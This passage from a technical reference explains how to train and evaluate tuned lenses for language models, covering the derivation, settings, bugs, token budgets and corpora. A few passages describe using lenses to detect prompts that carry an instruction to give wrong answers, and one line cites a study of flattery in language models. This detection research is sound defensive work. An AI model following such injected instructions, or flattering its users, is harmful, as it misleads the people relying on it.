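A change in subject matter can similarly lower a probe's performance. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes on Llama 3.1 8B averaged an AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from their own task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type of reasoning and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. An estimate from one task would therefore have overstated performance on the others. One can estimate the drop in advance by holding out whole groups of data, such as one mailbox or the most recent month. Kramár and colleagues also tested their threshold this way. They set it on harmless prompts unrelated to programming and tested it on harmless prompts about programming.

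The threshold can become wrong even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose the probe's scores for genuine email follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of genuine emails. In a new mailbox, the scores of all emails, spam and genuine, are one standard deviation higher. The AUROC is unchanged, but the probe now flags 9% of genuine emails. Resetting the threshold requires only genuine emails from the new mailbox. About 1,000 are needed to base the 1% rate on ten flagged emails.

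## Training a tuned lens, step by step

A tuned lens is a logit lens with a trained correction at each layer. The correction is meant to remove errors in the logit lens's predictions.

### Where the logit lens fails

Belrose and colleagues tried the logit lens on several models newer than GPT-2. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 in their example passage. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read. After "the cat sat on", for example, it would predict another "on".

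The logit lens also gives too much probability to some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the model's probability for each token v over a dataset to get p̄(v), and did the same for the lens at layer l to get q̄ₗ(v). They measured the bias as KL(p̄ ‖ q̄ₗ), which was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. A bias of 4 bits would arise if the lens gave every token that the model uses one sixteenth of its proper average probability and gave the rest to tokens that the model hardly ever predicts. The final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

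A bias of this size makes changes from layer to layer hard to interpret. If the lens's probability for "the" rises between layers 10 and 20, the layers in between may have added evidence for "the", or the lens's systematic bias against the word may have shrunk. Belrose and colleagues compare the lens to a person whose beliefs move in a predictable direction, so that anyone who knew the direction could bet against that person and expect to win.

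In 2021, nostalgebraist tried to adapt the method to GPT-Neo by passing the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before decoding it. Belrose and colleagues found that this helped only partly.

### Deriving the bias term and the matrix

Let sₗ be the sum of all the updates that the model adds to the residual stream from layer l to the end. The model's output is then exactly

p = softmax(U · norm(hₗ + sₗ))

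and the logit lens replaces sₗ with zero. Zero is a poor guess if the later layers add much the same vector for every token. Suppose they always add about 5 to one coordinate. The unembedding has adapted to vectors that include those 5 units, so a vector without them is unlike anything it decodes in normal use. The first correction is therefore a trained constant in place of zero:

softmax(U · norm(hₗ + bₗ))

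Adding a constant vector shifts every residual stream vector equally, so it cannot correct for the stream carrying the same information in different directions at different depths. Suppose layer 10 represents "the next word is a number" along the first coordinate, while the unembedding reads it from the second. Two vectors that differ only in the first coordinate still differ only there after the same constant is added to both. A matrix that swaps the two coordinates moves the difference to the second, where the unembedding can read it.

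Belrose and colleagues found evidence of such drift in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of the activations at different layers. The matrices became less similar as the distance between layers grew, and they often changed sharply at the last layer. Layer 4 introduced two outlier coordinates with such large variance that they dominated the comparison, but the drift remained after the researchers removed them.

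Outliers can also harm the logit lens through the final normalisation, which divides the vector by a measure of its size. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates of size 1, raising one coordinate to 200 makes all the others less than a third as large after normalisation as they would otherwise be.

The second correction is a trained change of basis, which completes the tuned-lens formula introduced earlier:

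qₗ = softmax(U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Approximating the missing updates by a linear function of the current vector gives the same formula. If sₗ ≈ Mₗhₗ + bₗ, then hₗ + sₗ ≈ (I + Mₗ)hₗ + bₗ, so Aₗ = I + Mₗ. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) write their lenses in this second form in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*.

The approximation has limits because the later layers are not linear, but most single layers seem to change the representation only a little. Belrose and colleagues replaced each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B with the identity function, one at a time. Perplexity barely rose except when they removed the first layer, which did serious damage.

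Both lenses suit models that normalise the residual stream at the input of each component, as most current language models do. Belrose and colleagues left OPT-350M out of their comparison because it normalises after each component instead.

### The loss and its target

The loss at layer l is KL(p ‖ qₗ), the divergence from the model's final distribution p to the lens distribution qₗ, averaged over token positions. At each position, its gradient with respect to the lens's logit for token v is qₗ(v) − p(v), so training raises the logits of tokens that get too little probability and lowers those of tokens that get too much. Cross-entropy between p and qₗ has the same gradient, because it differs from the KL divergence only by the entropy of p, which does not depend on the lens. The KL divergence is easier to interpret because it is zero when the two distributions match.

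Training on the true next token would reward the lens for using information that the model has not learned to use. Suppose the stream holds enough information to identify Canberra as the capital of Australia, but the model predicts "Sydney". A lens trained on true tokens could learn to output "Canberra", and a reader might wrongly conclude that the later layers had changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one. The loss above instead rewards the lens for matching the model's prediction, "Sydney".

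The model's distribution is also a less noisy target than the true next token. If three words are equally plausible, the true token varies among them from passage to passage, while p assigns each a probability of about a third every time.

However, a lens trained to match the final output can learn to do some of the computation that the model does after layer l. Pettyjohn and colleagues cite an observation that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations in this way. If a lens predicts "billion" at layer 5, it shows that an affine map can recover the word from the activations there, but the model may not have computed that prediction yet.

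The normalisation and the unembedding stay frozen partly because of size and training speed, as explained earlier. Freezing them also means that every translator must produce its output in the coordinates of the final layer, where each row of U already corresponds to one vocabulary item. If each layer had its own unembedding, a difference between the predictions at layers 10 and 11 could come from the separately learned unembeddings. Belrose and colleagues compare the tuned lens to model stitching, in which an affine map joins the lower layers of one frozen network to the upper layers of another.

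### The training loop

The procedure of Belrose and colleagues trains the translators for all layers at once:

1. Set some documents aside for evaluation. Concatenate the rest and cut the result into chunks of 2,048 tokens.
2. Set every Aₗ to the identity matrix and every bₗ to zero.
3. Run the frozen model once on a batch of chunks. Keep the vector hₗ at each layer and the final distribution p, and detach them, so that no gradient can flow back into the model.
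4. At each layer, compute Aₗhₗ + bₗ and decode it with the model's own normalisation and unembedding to get qₗ.
5. Compute KL(p ‖ qₗ) at every position, average over positions and sum over layers.
6. Compute the gradient of this sum for all Aₗ and bₗ. Accumulate gradients over batches until they cover 2¹⁸ (262,144) tokens, which is 128 chunks.
7. Clip the gradient to a length of at most 1, update the translators and clear the gradient.
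8. Repeat from step 3 with new text while the learning rate falls to zero.

Because the hₗ are detached, the loss at layer 10 sends gradient only to the translator at layer 10. Summing the losses therefore trains many separate lenses on the same forward pass. To save memory, a program can compute the gradient one layer at a time and discard that layer's vocabulary scores before moving on. The lenses can still affect each other through gradient clipping if the software measures the gradient's norm over all translators together, because a very large gradient at one layer then shrinks the update at every layer.

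Each lens starts as the identity, which makes it equivalent to the logit lens, so the first loss measures how far the logit lens's predictions are from the model's. Din and colleagues proposed a related method at about the same time, but Belrose and colleagues left the comparison to future work.

### Optimizer settings

Belrose and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. Two groups in 2026 instead used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size.

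| Setting | Belrose and colleagues | Lombardo and colleagues | Pettyjohn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD with Nesterov momentum | AdamW | AdamW |
| Base learning rate | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Schedule | linear decay | warm-up, then linear decay | warm-up for Llama only, cosine decay to zero |
| Warm-up steps | none given | 50 | 50 for Llama, 0 for GPT-2 |
| Optimizer steps | 250 | 500 | 250 for Llama, 1,000 for GPT-2 |
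| Weight decay | 0.001 | not given | 0 |
| Gradient clipping | 1 | not given | 1 |

Belrose and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.25 when they included the model's last layer in the lens, as they did for GPT-Neo.

An SGD learning rate of 1.0 produces small updates because the gradient is clipped to a length of at most 1. A translator of width 4,096 has 16.8 million parameters, so by this reference's arithmetic, one SGD step before momentum changes the entries by a root mean square of at most about 0.00024. An AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.001 can change every entry by about 0.001.

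Momentum adds earlier gradients to the current one. In the usual implementation, a momentum of 0.9 makes the steps up to ten times as large while the gradient keeps pointing the same way. Belrose and colleagues do not report the momentum they used. A reimplementation by COAI Research pairs 0.9 with a learning rate of 1.0, so anyone copying the SGD settings should check whether the software scales the learning rate down to compensate. The reimplementation's example scripts train for 50 steps to run quickly, so the resulting lenses are only demonstrations.

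Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually over the first steps. At first, AdamW estimates each gradient's usual size from only a few batches, and small steps limit the effect of any error.

The effect of weight decay depends on how the program stores the translator. If the program stores Mₗ and computes (I + Mₗ)hₗ + bₗ, decay pulls Mₗ towards zero and the lens towards the logit lens. If it stores Aₗ directly, decay pulls Aₗ towards zero instead of towards the identity matrix, which would give the logit lens.

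None of the three papers compares SGD with AdamW under equal conditions, and Pettyjohn and colleagues state that they did not tune their optimizer settings. The switch to AdamW may therefore be mostly habit. A researcher with a new model can start with the settings in either column and check whether the loss on held-out text has levelled off.

### The library and its fitted lenses

The *Tuned Lens* library can train a lens with one command. In the tutorial, Tuned Lens' *Training and evaluating lenses*, the user names a model, a text file and an output folder, and the library downloads the model, trains the translators with default settings and saves them. It can split the text between several GPUs. If the model is too large for one GPU, the library can divide the model's weights between them while each GPU keeps a full copy of the lens. It can also log training curves and resume an interrupted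 run from a checkpoint.

A second command evaluates a saved lens. The tutorial trains the lens on the validation split of the Pile, an open text corpus, and evaluates it on 16.4 million tokens from the test split.

Loading the model in 8-bit precision takes roughly half the memory of 16-bit, but the library cannot combine it with splitting the model across GPUs or offloading part of it to CPU memory. Translators trained this way fit the activations of the 8-bit model, so it is safest to evaluate and use them at the same precision.

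Tuned Lens has functions that plot predictions layer by layer and compute the total variation between two predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The class in *tuned_lens.nn.unembed* can also search for a hidden vector that would produce a given list of vocabulary scores. An exact match is usually impossible because the vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary.

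Belrose and colleagues released fitted lenses for the models in most common use at the time. Their experiments cover GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT, Pythia, BLOOM, LLaMA 13B and the chat model Vicuna 13B. EleutherAI hosts a 9.59 GB *Tuned Lens* repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A complete lens for Llama 3 8B would be about 2.1 GB at four bytes per parameter (calculated from the parameter count given earlier), so the repository can hold only a few lenses for large models. It is worth checking that the repository has a lens for the exact model before planning an analysis around it. Users can also contribute lenses, along with the name of the model, the training data and the command they ran.

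The *Tuned Lens* documentation warns that the package has not reached version 1.0 and that its interface may change without a new major version number. Projects that depend on the package should record which version they used.

### Measuring agreement with the model

The most direct measure of a lens is its training loss on held-out text, reported separately for each layer. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a full tuned lens on the smallest GPT-2. Its KL divergence averaged 0.54 nats over the 12 layers but was only 0.039 to 0.049 at the last, depending on the random seed. An average over layers therefore says little about any one of them, and a difference of 0.01 between two lenses at the last layer may be noise. (The last lens presumably reads the input of the final layer. At the output, the identity would already give a KL divergence of zero.)

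The logit lens, evaluated on the same tokens, is the natural baseline. Comparing the loss on training and held-out text shows whether the translators have overfitted. Lombardo and colleagues compared the two losses at every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and found them close throughout.

Perplexity compares the lens's predictions with the actual text rather than with the model's output. It is the exponential of the average of −log qₗ(true next token). A perplexity of 20 means that the lens is as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Belrose and colleagues found much lower perplexity for the tuned lens than for the logit lens across the models they tested. On BLOOM 560M this held whether or not they kept the model's last layer in the lens, so the translators help even when the lens keeps that layer. A low perplexity is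 weaker evidence of fidelity to the model than a low KL divergence, because a lens could predict the text well where the model does not.

The marginal bias should also fall, and on GPT-Neo-2.7B the tuned lens had a much lower bias than the logit lens. But a lens with zero bias can still be inaccurate. For example, suppose a model with a two-token vocabulary gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at half of the positions, and 0.1 and 0.9 at the other half. A lens that always gives each token 0.5 matches the model's average probabilities, so its bias is zero, but its KL divergence is 0.37 nats at every position.

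Top-1 agreement is the share of positions where the lens and the model rank the same token first. It is easy to understand, but it ignores the rest of the distribution. Lombardo and colleagues divide the layers of their models into three phases. In the first, the trained lens agrees with the model at roughly 20% to 35% of positions, compared with about 1% for the logit lens. In the second, the trained lens rises to about 56%, while the logit lens stays between 3% and 10%. The logit lens reaches 30% to 50% only in the last phase.

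They interpret the early scores as evidence that the model has already placed the final token among several candidates. Part of the result could have a simpler explanation, since an affine map at layer 1 can learn which tokens usually follow the current one. For example, predicting "of" after "because" is often right without any further processing. A lens trained on the input embeddings would show how much of the score comes from such word pairs.

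Papers also use the term "top-1 agreement" differently. Pettyjohn and colleagues report 88.8% for a reduced version of the last GPT-2 lens, but they measure its agreement with the full tuned lens rather than with GPT-2.

If the representation drifts gradually, a translator should also work fairly well at neighbouring layers. Belrose and colleagues define the transfer penalty as the increase in cross-entropy when a translator trained at layer l decodes the activations of layer l′. In Pythia 12B the penalties were mostly low, especially between neighbours, and they were lower for layers with more similar covariances (Spearman correlation −0.78). Translators trained on layers with the two outlier coordinates did worse on layers without them than the reverse. A sudden high penalty between neighbours is therefore a reason to check for outliers before suspecting a problem with the training.

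A final check is whether the lens helps with a practical task. Belrose and colleagues fitted outlier detectors to the lens's layer-by-layer predictions on normal multiple-choice prompts to Pythia 12B, then tested whether the detectors could recognise prompts containing an instruction to give a wrong answer. On five of nine tasks, the AUROC was between 0.98 and 1. With the logit lens, it was as low as 0.61 on some of the same tasks. However, a method that measured how unusual the middle-layer activations were, without using a lens, scored 1.00 on all five. On the other four, it did better than the tuned lens on two and worse on one.

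### Testing whether the model uses the same directions

All of these measures compare outputs, but a translator could get the right output using directions in the residual stream that correlate with the prediction and that the model's later layers ignore. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a method they call causal basis extraction.

The method first needs a way to remove one direction v from an activation. Setting the component along v to zero can be misleading. If that component is always close to 50, it carries almost no information about the text, but removing it produces a vector the model never encounters and may disrupt it badly. The researchers instead replaced the component with its average over the dataset. With m as the mean activation and v of length 1, the altered vector is

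r(h, v) = h + (m · v − h · v) v

The influence of v on the lens is the average KL divergence between its predictions before and after this change:

σ(v) = mean of KL( f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)) )

where f is the lens. An optimizer searches for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The search uses a batch of 131,072 tokens. The researchers then removed each direction from the model's own residual stream, let the remaining layers run, and measured how much the model's final distribution changed.

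At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens correlated strongly with its influence on the model (Spearman correlation 0.89). No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens overall, and even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

This is good evidence that the lens does not depend mainly on features the model ignores. However, the search looks for directions that influence the lens, so it could miss directions that affect only the model, through nonlinear steps. Directions along which activations vary a lot may also affect almost any readout, so a comparison with directions chosen only for their variance would show how much of the correlation is specific to the tuned lens.

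A second experiment tested whether removing information changes the lens's and the model's predictions in the same way. For each layer of Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions and replaced the activation's components along them with those from another text. They recorded how the log-probability of each vocabulary item changed in the lens and in the model. Their similarity score is essentially a correlation between the two sets of changes, weighted by the model's original probabilities so that tokens it considered unlikely count for little. The score was higher at later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

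Even a lens that passes both tests does not show where to intervene. Pettyjohn and colleagues used lenses to locate toxic language in several kinds of component of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then tried to reduce it by altering each kind. The amount of toxicity a lens detected correlated negatively (−0.43) with the benefit of intervening. MLP outputs showed the least toxicity, but altering them reduced toxicity the most.

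### Common errors

Testing an identity translator on the last layer's output before training catches several mistakes. With the output taken before the final normalisation, the translator must reproduce the model's own probabilities, with a KL divergence of zero apart from rounding.

The test fails if the code applies the final normalisation twice. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the last hidden state that a model returns has usually been through this normalisation already. A second pass changes the result because the normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. For example, with learned scales of 1 and 2, dividing the vector (1, 1) by its root mean square and applying the scales gives (1, 2). Doing so again gives about (0.63, 2.53), which makes the second coordinate four times the first instead of twice.

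The opposite mistake is to leave out the normalisation, which is easy to do when following some short descriptions of the method. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which used tuned lenses to study flattery in language models, describes the lens as an affine map followed by the unembedding, without mentioning the normalisation between them.

Misindexed layers are harder to notice. For a model with 32 layers, the same library returns 33 hidden states, and the one at index 0 holds the embeddings. A lens can train normally with every layer label off by one, and only the conclusions about depth will be wrong. A downloaded lens applied one layer too early or too late will often still give reasonable predictions, since translators transfer well between neighbouring layers. Recording whether "layer 20" means the input or the output of that layer prevents this error.

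Reversing the KL divergence by mistake also produces a lens that seems to work. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the lens gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The correct loss, KL(p ‖ qₗ), is 1.61 nats, but KL(qₗ ‖ p) is only 0.64. The reversed loss therefore penalizes a lens less for putting nearly all its probability on one of two plausible continuations. The mistake is easy to make in PyTorch because its KL function takes the lens's log-probabilities first and the model's distribution second, the opposite of the order in mathematical notation.

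| Error | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off gradients while decoding | the translators never change | freeze the weights of the normalisation and U, but let gradients pass through them |
| Averaging the loss over the vocabulary | the loss is V times too small, so SGD hardly learns | sum over the vocabulary and average over positions |
| Computing log-probabilities in 16-bit precision | rounding errors swamp small differences | use 32-bit precision for this step |
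| Leaving dropout on | the model's output varies at random | switch the model to evaluation mode |
| Letting hooks run during recomputation | the program processes some activations twice | skip the hook on the second pass |

AdamW can hide the vocabulary-averaging error because it rescales the gradient, so the only sign may be an unusually small loss. Numerical precision matters most at late layers. In the common bfloat16 format, numbers between 8 and 16 are rounded to multiples of 1/16, so a log-probability of −10.03 becomes −10 or −10.06. This error of about 0.03 is close to the entire KL divergence of the last GPT-2 lens.

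The hook error occurs with gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding activations and recomputing them to calculate the gradient. Each hook then runs twice on the same text. Pettyjohn and colleagues' software marks the second pass so that the hooks can skip it.

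## How many tokens a tuned lens needs

Most published tuned lenses were trained on 65 million to 262 million tokens. The lower figure is equivalent to about 218,000 emails of 300 tokens each. The number of tokens needed doesn't grow with the number of layers, because each forward pass of the model produces training data for every layer's translator.

### Budgets in published runs

One recent study processed far more tokens, but from a much smaller text. In *L3*, Tseng and De Sa (2026) gave a language model extra layers that look up stored vectors for each token, and used lenses to see how these layers change the model's prediction. They call their method a tuned lens, but they trained a new normalisation and unembedding at each layer instead of a translator. They trained on 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, and went through them 500 times.

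The totals below are calculated from the reported steps and batch sizes.

| Run | Optimizer steps | Tokens per step | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues, models up to 20B | 250 | 262,144 | 65.5 million |
| Lombardo and colleagues, 1B to 32B | 500 | 262,144 | 131 million |
| Pettyjohn and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | 1,000 | 262,144 | 262 million |
| Pettyjohn and colleagues, Llama 8B | 250 | 327,680 | 81.9 million |
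| Pettyjohn and colleagues, Llama 70B | 250 | 393,216 | 98.3 million |
| Tseng and De Sa, 2.6B | 256,000 | 8,192 | 2.1 billion (4.2 million distinct) |

The larger batches for the Llama models result from rounding. Pettyjohn and colleagues aimed for 262,144 tokens per step on every model, but each step had to be a whole number of passes across all the GPUs. For the 8B model, 40 GPUs processed 81,920 tokens per pass, so each step took four passes, or 327,680 tokens. The table is therefore not evidence that larger models need more tokens.

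The same team also ran eight steps on Llama 405B to check that training would work at that size. The run used 196,608 tokens, fewer than one step of the original recipe, and the team does not claim the resulting lens is useful.

Lombardo and colleagues say they trained their lenses on 226 million tokens. But that is the size of the subset they prepared, and 500 steps would use only 58% of it.

### What one token contributes

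Each token gives a lens V target probabilities, but the model computes its V logits from a vector of d numbers, so the distribution has at most d degrees of freedom. In Llama 3 8B, d is 4,096 and V is 128,256. Even 4,096 is far more than the single bit in a spam label.

If a translator only had to reproduce the model's final-layer vector, each of the 4,096 output coordinates would be a separate linear regression with 4,097 unknowns. Every token would add one equation to each regression, so about 4,100 tokens, or 14 emails, would be enough to determine all 16.8 million parameters. The original recipe uses 65.5 million tokens, 16,000 times as many. The actual loss is not a linear regression, but the comparison explains why a few tokens per parameter can be plenty.

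The model's distribution is also a less noisy target than the true next token. In the earlier example of three equally plausible words, suppose the lens already gives each a probability of 1/3. The gradient with respect to the logits is zero when the target is the distribution, but when the target is the true next token, its expected squared length is 1 − Σ p(v)², which is 2/3 here, so training keeps pushing a correct lens in random directions. Estimating a probability of 1/3 from observed words with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 2,200 occurrences of the same context, while the model's distribution gives the probability from one.

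Extra tokens from the same passage add less information than tokens from other documents, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. They share a topic, author and format, and attention computes their vectors from almost the same preceding text. A thousand tokens from one contract therefore cover fewer situations than one token from each of a thousand documents.

The formula for the effective size of a test set with related texts can be used to estimate roughly how much correlation between tokens reduces the effective amount of data. If the tokens in a chunk of 2,048 had an average correlation of only 0.01, each chunk would be equivalent to about 95 independent tokens, and the full 65.5 million tokens to about 3 million. The 0.01 is an assumption, and the true correlation depends on the layer and the text, but the calculation shows why each batch should draw on many documents. The original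 recipe uses 128 chunks per batch and 32,000 in the full run.

### Evidence that training has converged

On GPT-2, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the KL divergence at step 250 was 12% to 35% higher than at step 1,000, depending on the lens variant. It settled to within 5% of its final value between steps 625 and 875, or after 164 to 229 million tokens, well above the original budget of 65.5 million.

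However, a researcher who plans for 250 steps would probably lose less than 12% to 35%. The GPT-2 runs used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate after a fraction s of the run is

½ (1 + cos(πs)) × the peak rate

At step 250 of 1,000, the learning rate is still 85% of its peak. Updates of that size keep the weights moving around a good solution instead of letting them settle on it. A run designed to end at step 250 would have reduced its learning rate to zero by then, so its loss would probably be lower.

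The range of 625 to 875 steps also depends on the schedule. The learning rate falls to 31% of its peak by step 625 and 4% by step 875, so the loss could not have changed much after that. The "final value" is the loss at the end of the run, and a run of 2,000 steps might have reached a lower loss. The default lenses in these tests had restricted translators with about a sixth of the usual weights, and full translators might converge at a different speed.

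For Llama 8B, the loss curve flattened between steps 150 and 200, or 49 to 66 million tokens. Pettyjohn and colleagues aptly call these runs "schedule-converged". If the cosine decay began after the 50 warm-up steps, the learning rate had fallen to 15% of its peak by step 200, and the last 50 steps account for about 2% of the learning rate summed over the whole run.

A loss curve that flattens as the learning rate approaches zero doesn't show that the lens has had enough data. Suppose a weight has to move from 0 to 1, but the learning rate reaches zero when the weight is at 0.6. The loss stops falling, just as it would if the weight had reached 1. Adding text at that point would change nothing because the learning rate is zero, but a longer schedule with more text could bring the weight closer to 1.

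The results for Llama 70B are more informative because some layers stopped improving early. The early layers stopped by about step 80, and the average over layers stopped improving by about step 100, or 39 million tokens. The learning rate was still about 85% of its peak then, so the schedule cannot explain the plateau. The last layers improved until about step 180, and the final layer was still improving at step 250. The team concludes that a longer schedule would mainly help the final layer. A researcher interested in the early and middle layers of a large model may need no more than the original budget, though the evidence comes from 11 checkpoints of restricted translators, scored on a small sample of text.

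A better test would be to train separate lenses for 125, 250 and 500 steps, reduce the learning rate to zero in each run, and compare them on the same held-out text. If doubling the number of steps improves the loss by less than the difference between random seeds, training on more tokens is unlikely to be worthwhile. The convergence figures above can't replace this comparison because they all come from points along a single schedule.

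### Matching losses and overfitting

Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the lenses did not overfit, because the training and validation losses match closely. This is plausible given the number of tokens. In an ordinary linear regression with 4,097 unknowns and n independent samples, the held-out error exceeds the training error by a fraction of about 2 × 4,097/n. If 131 million correlated tokens are equivalent to 6 million independent ones, the gap is about 0.1%.

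But matching training and validation losses are weaker evidence when a lens sees each token only once. The 500 steps needed just over half of the prepared subset, so the run didn't have to repeat any text. The training loss on each batch, if measured before the update, is then already a loss on unseen text. It will be close to the validation loss if the two sets contain similar material, and here both came from the same mixture of sources. A stronger test would score the finished lens again on text from early in its training.

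Matching losses on the training and held-out text also don't show that the lens has had enough training. The losses of an untrained lens, which is just the logit lens, match because it hasn't been fitted to any text. A small gap rules out memorisation of the training text, but both losses might still fall with more steps.

The risk of overfitting is greater in Tseng and De Sa's setup. Their 2.6B model has a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 180,000, so each new unembedding has 369 million weights, compared with 4.2 million for a translator. Each vocabulary item has its own row of 2,048 weights, but the average item occurs only about 23 times in 4.2 million tokens, and most items occur less often. The model's output distribution also gives some information about an item at positions where it doesn't occur, but rare items get little probability at most of those positions. A translator has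 less of this problem because all vocabulary items share its weights.

A lens trained on the same text 500 times could memorise it. Tseng and De Sa started from the model's own normalisation and unembedding and used weight decay, both of which should limit memorisation, but they don't describe a separate evaluation set for the lens.

Their main finding may still hold. The KL divergence dropped sharply after layers 4 and 16, where they had inserted the lookup layers, while it fell smoothly in an ordinary model. Memorisation could lower the values for both models, but it would be unlikely to produce drops at just those two layers. The absolute values are less reliable, and they can't be compared directly with those in other studies because the loss formula puts the lens's distribution first instead of the model's.

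Lens training needs no labels, so there is usually enough text to avoid repeating any. Reusing text makes more sense when the relevant material is scarce, as with a company's private documents, and then a held-out set is essential.

### Tokens for evaluation

The size of the evaluation sample has varied even more than the training budget. The table shows how precisely each sample would measure the average KL divergence at one layer, assuming the KL divergence has a standard deviation of 1 nat across tokens and a correlation of 0.01 between tokens in the same chunk. The calculation uses chunks of 2,048 tokens for the two largest samples and 1,024 for the others.

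| Evaluation | Tokens | Chunks | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardo and colleagues | 18.66 million | 9,100 | 0.001 |
| Belrose and colleagues | 16.4 million | 8,000 | 0.001 |
| Pettyjohn and colleagues, GPT-2 | 131,072 | 128 | 0.009 |
| Pettyjohn and colleagues, 8B convergence | about 32,000 | 32 | 0.02 |
| Pettyjohn and colleagues, 70B convergence | about 4,000 | 4 | 0.05 |

The number of chunks matters as much as the number of tokens. A sample of 4,000 tokens may contain only four chunks, and one unusual chunk could shift the average.

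Small samples are much less of a problem when every lens or checkpoint is scored on the same text. A passage that is hard to predict raises the loss of all of them, so most of the error cancels when their losses are compared. The 70B sample can therefore show that a curve has flattened, even though it gives only a rough value for the loss. Pettyjohn and colleagues likewise say that these diagnostics support claims about convergence but not comparisons with KL values from other protocols.

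Some measures use even smaller samples because they take longer to compute. In the GPT-2 study, the correlation between two lenses' log-probabilities uses 8,192 positions per layer, and the agreement between their rankings of the top 100 tokens uses 512.

A larger evaluation sample does not reduce the variation between training runs. For instance, scoring a single GPT-2 lens on 16 million tokens would not reveal the 0.01-nat spread between seeds mentioned earlier. Training with more seeds may be a better use of the extra computation when trying to detect a small difference between two training methods.

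Under the assumptions in the table, about 450,000 tokens in chunks of 1,024 would reduce the standard error to 0.005 nats. This is less than 1% of the original training budget. To estimate the actual error at each layer, one can resample whole chunks, as with the email templates earlier.

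## The choice of corpus for a tuned lens

A tuned lens can train on any text, but each translator learns to handle only the activations that the text produces. Researchers usually choose text that resembles the model's pretraining data but wasn't part of it.

### Held-out pretraining text

Developers usually set aside part of the pretraining data as a validation set. When Belrose and colleagues could get this set, they trained the translators on one slice of it and evaluated them on another. The translators' training text then has much the same mix of sources as the model's pretraining data, and researchers can check on the second slice whether the lens has overfitted.

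The same practice avoids training the lens on text that the model was trained on. Belrose and colleagues don't give a reason for this when they describe their set-up, so this explanation is an inference. A model can memorise passages that appear many times in its training data. After "It was the best of times, it was the", for instance, it may give almost all its probability to "worst". A target like this contains little information about how the model distributes probability among alternatives. The activations may also reflect recall of the passage, while the lens will mostly be used on text that wasn't in the model's training data.

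Evaluating a tuned lens on memorised text could bias the KL divergence in either direction. The divergence would be unusually low if the next word could be read from an early layer, and unusually high if the model retrieved the word only in its last layers.

For most text the risk is probably small, because a large corpus contains most passages only once or a few times. Belrose and colleagues departed from the practice themselves for LLaMA 13B. They trained that lens on part of RedPajama, an open replication of LLaMA's training set, so the model had probably seen much of the text. Its translators still beat the logit lens by a wide margin on a fine-tuned version of the model. A proper test would compare two lenses, one trained on text the model had seen and one on unseen text from the same sources.

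### Models without a public validation set

GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation sets, so Belrose and colleagues used the validation set of the Pile for both. OPT's validation set is also private, but a member of the OPT team helped them train a lens on it. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained all their lenses, including those for Llama 3, on the Pile and applied no filtering.

Other corpora in use by 2026 include SlimPajama and a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. SlimPajama is a deduplicated version of RedPajama, and its sources include web pages from Common Crawl and C4, code from GitHub, arXiv papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange.

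A substitute validation set may contain text the model was trained on. The Pile's validation set is held out only for models trained on the rest of the Pile, such as Pythia. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and part of the Pile was collected the same way, so GPT-2's training data may include some of the validation pages. Outsiders can't check this for Llama 3, because Meta has not published its training data. Using text written after the model's training data was collected avoids most of the problem, although new documents can still quote old ones.

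A corpus can also have the wrong mix of text for the model. BLOOM's training data covers 46 natural languages, while the Pile is mostly English. Fitting a BLOOM lens on the Pile therefore uses little text in most of those languages. Measuring the lens's perplexity on more Pile text would not reveal poor performance in them.

### Swapping one corpus for another

The most direct evidence that the corpus makes little difference comes from a footnote by Pettyjohn and colleagues. In a preliminary check, they replaced their corpus with another and found negligible differences in KL divergence at the final layer and across layers. They suggest that the model's representations determine most of a lens's quality, but add that they did not study the question systematically. They don't give the size of the differences or name the second corpus, so it's unclear how dissimilar the two corpora were. Comparing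 two broad collections of English web text would be a much weaker test than comparing English novels with Python code.

Their applications provide indirect support. They used lenses fitted on the Pile to detect prompt injections in multiple-choice questions, following the experiment by Belrose and colleagues described earlier. On the five tasks where the original study reported near-perfect detection, the average AUROC was 0.997 for each of the three model sizes. With Llama 70B, the trained lens also scored higher than the logit lens on two sets of science questions, with 0.80 against 0.68 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 against 0.56 on SciQ.

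A lens fitted on general text can therefore be useful on prompts of a very different kind. But the detector only needs the lens's readings to differ between attacked and normal prompts. If the lens gave too much probability to "the" in both cases, the error would mostly cancel. The same error could mislead someone who reads the top token at layer 20 as the model's current guess.

### Moving a lens to a fine-tuned model

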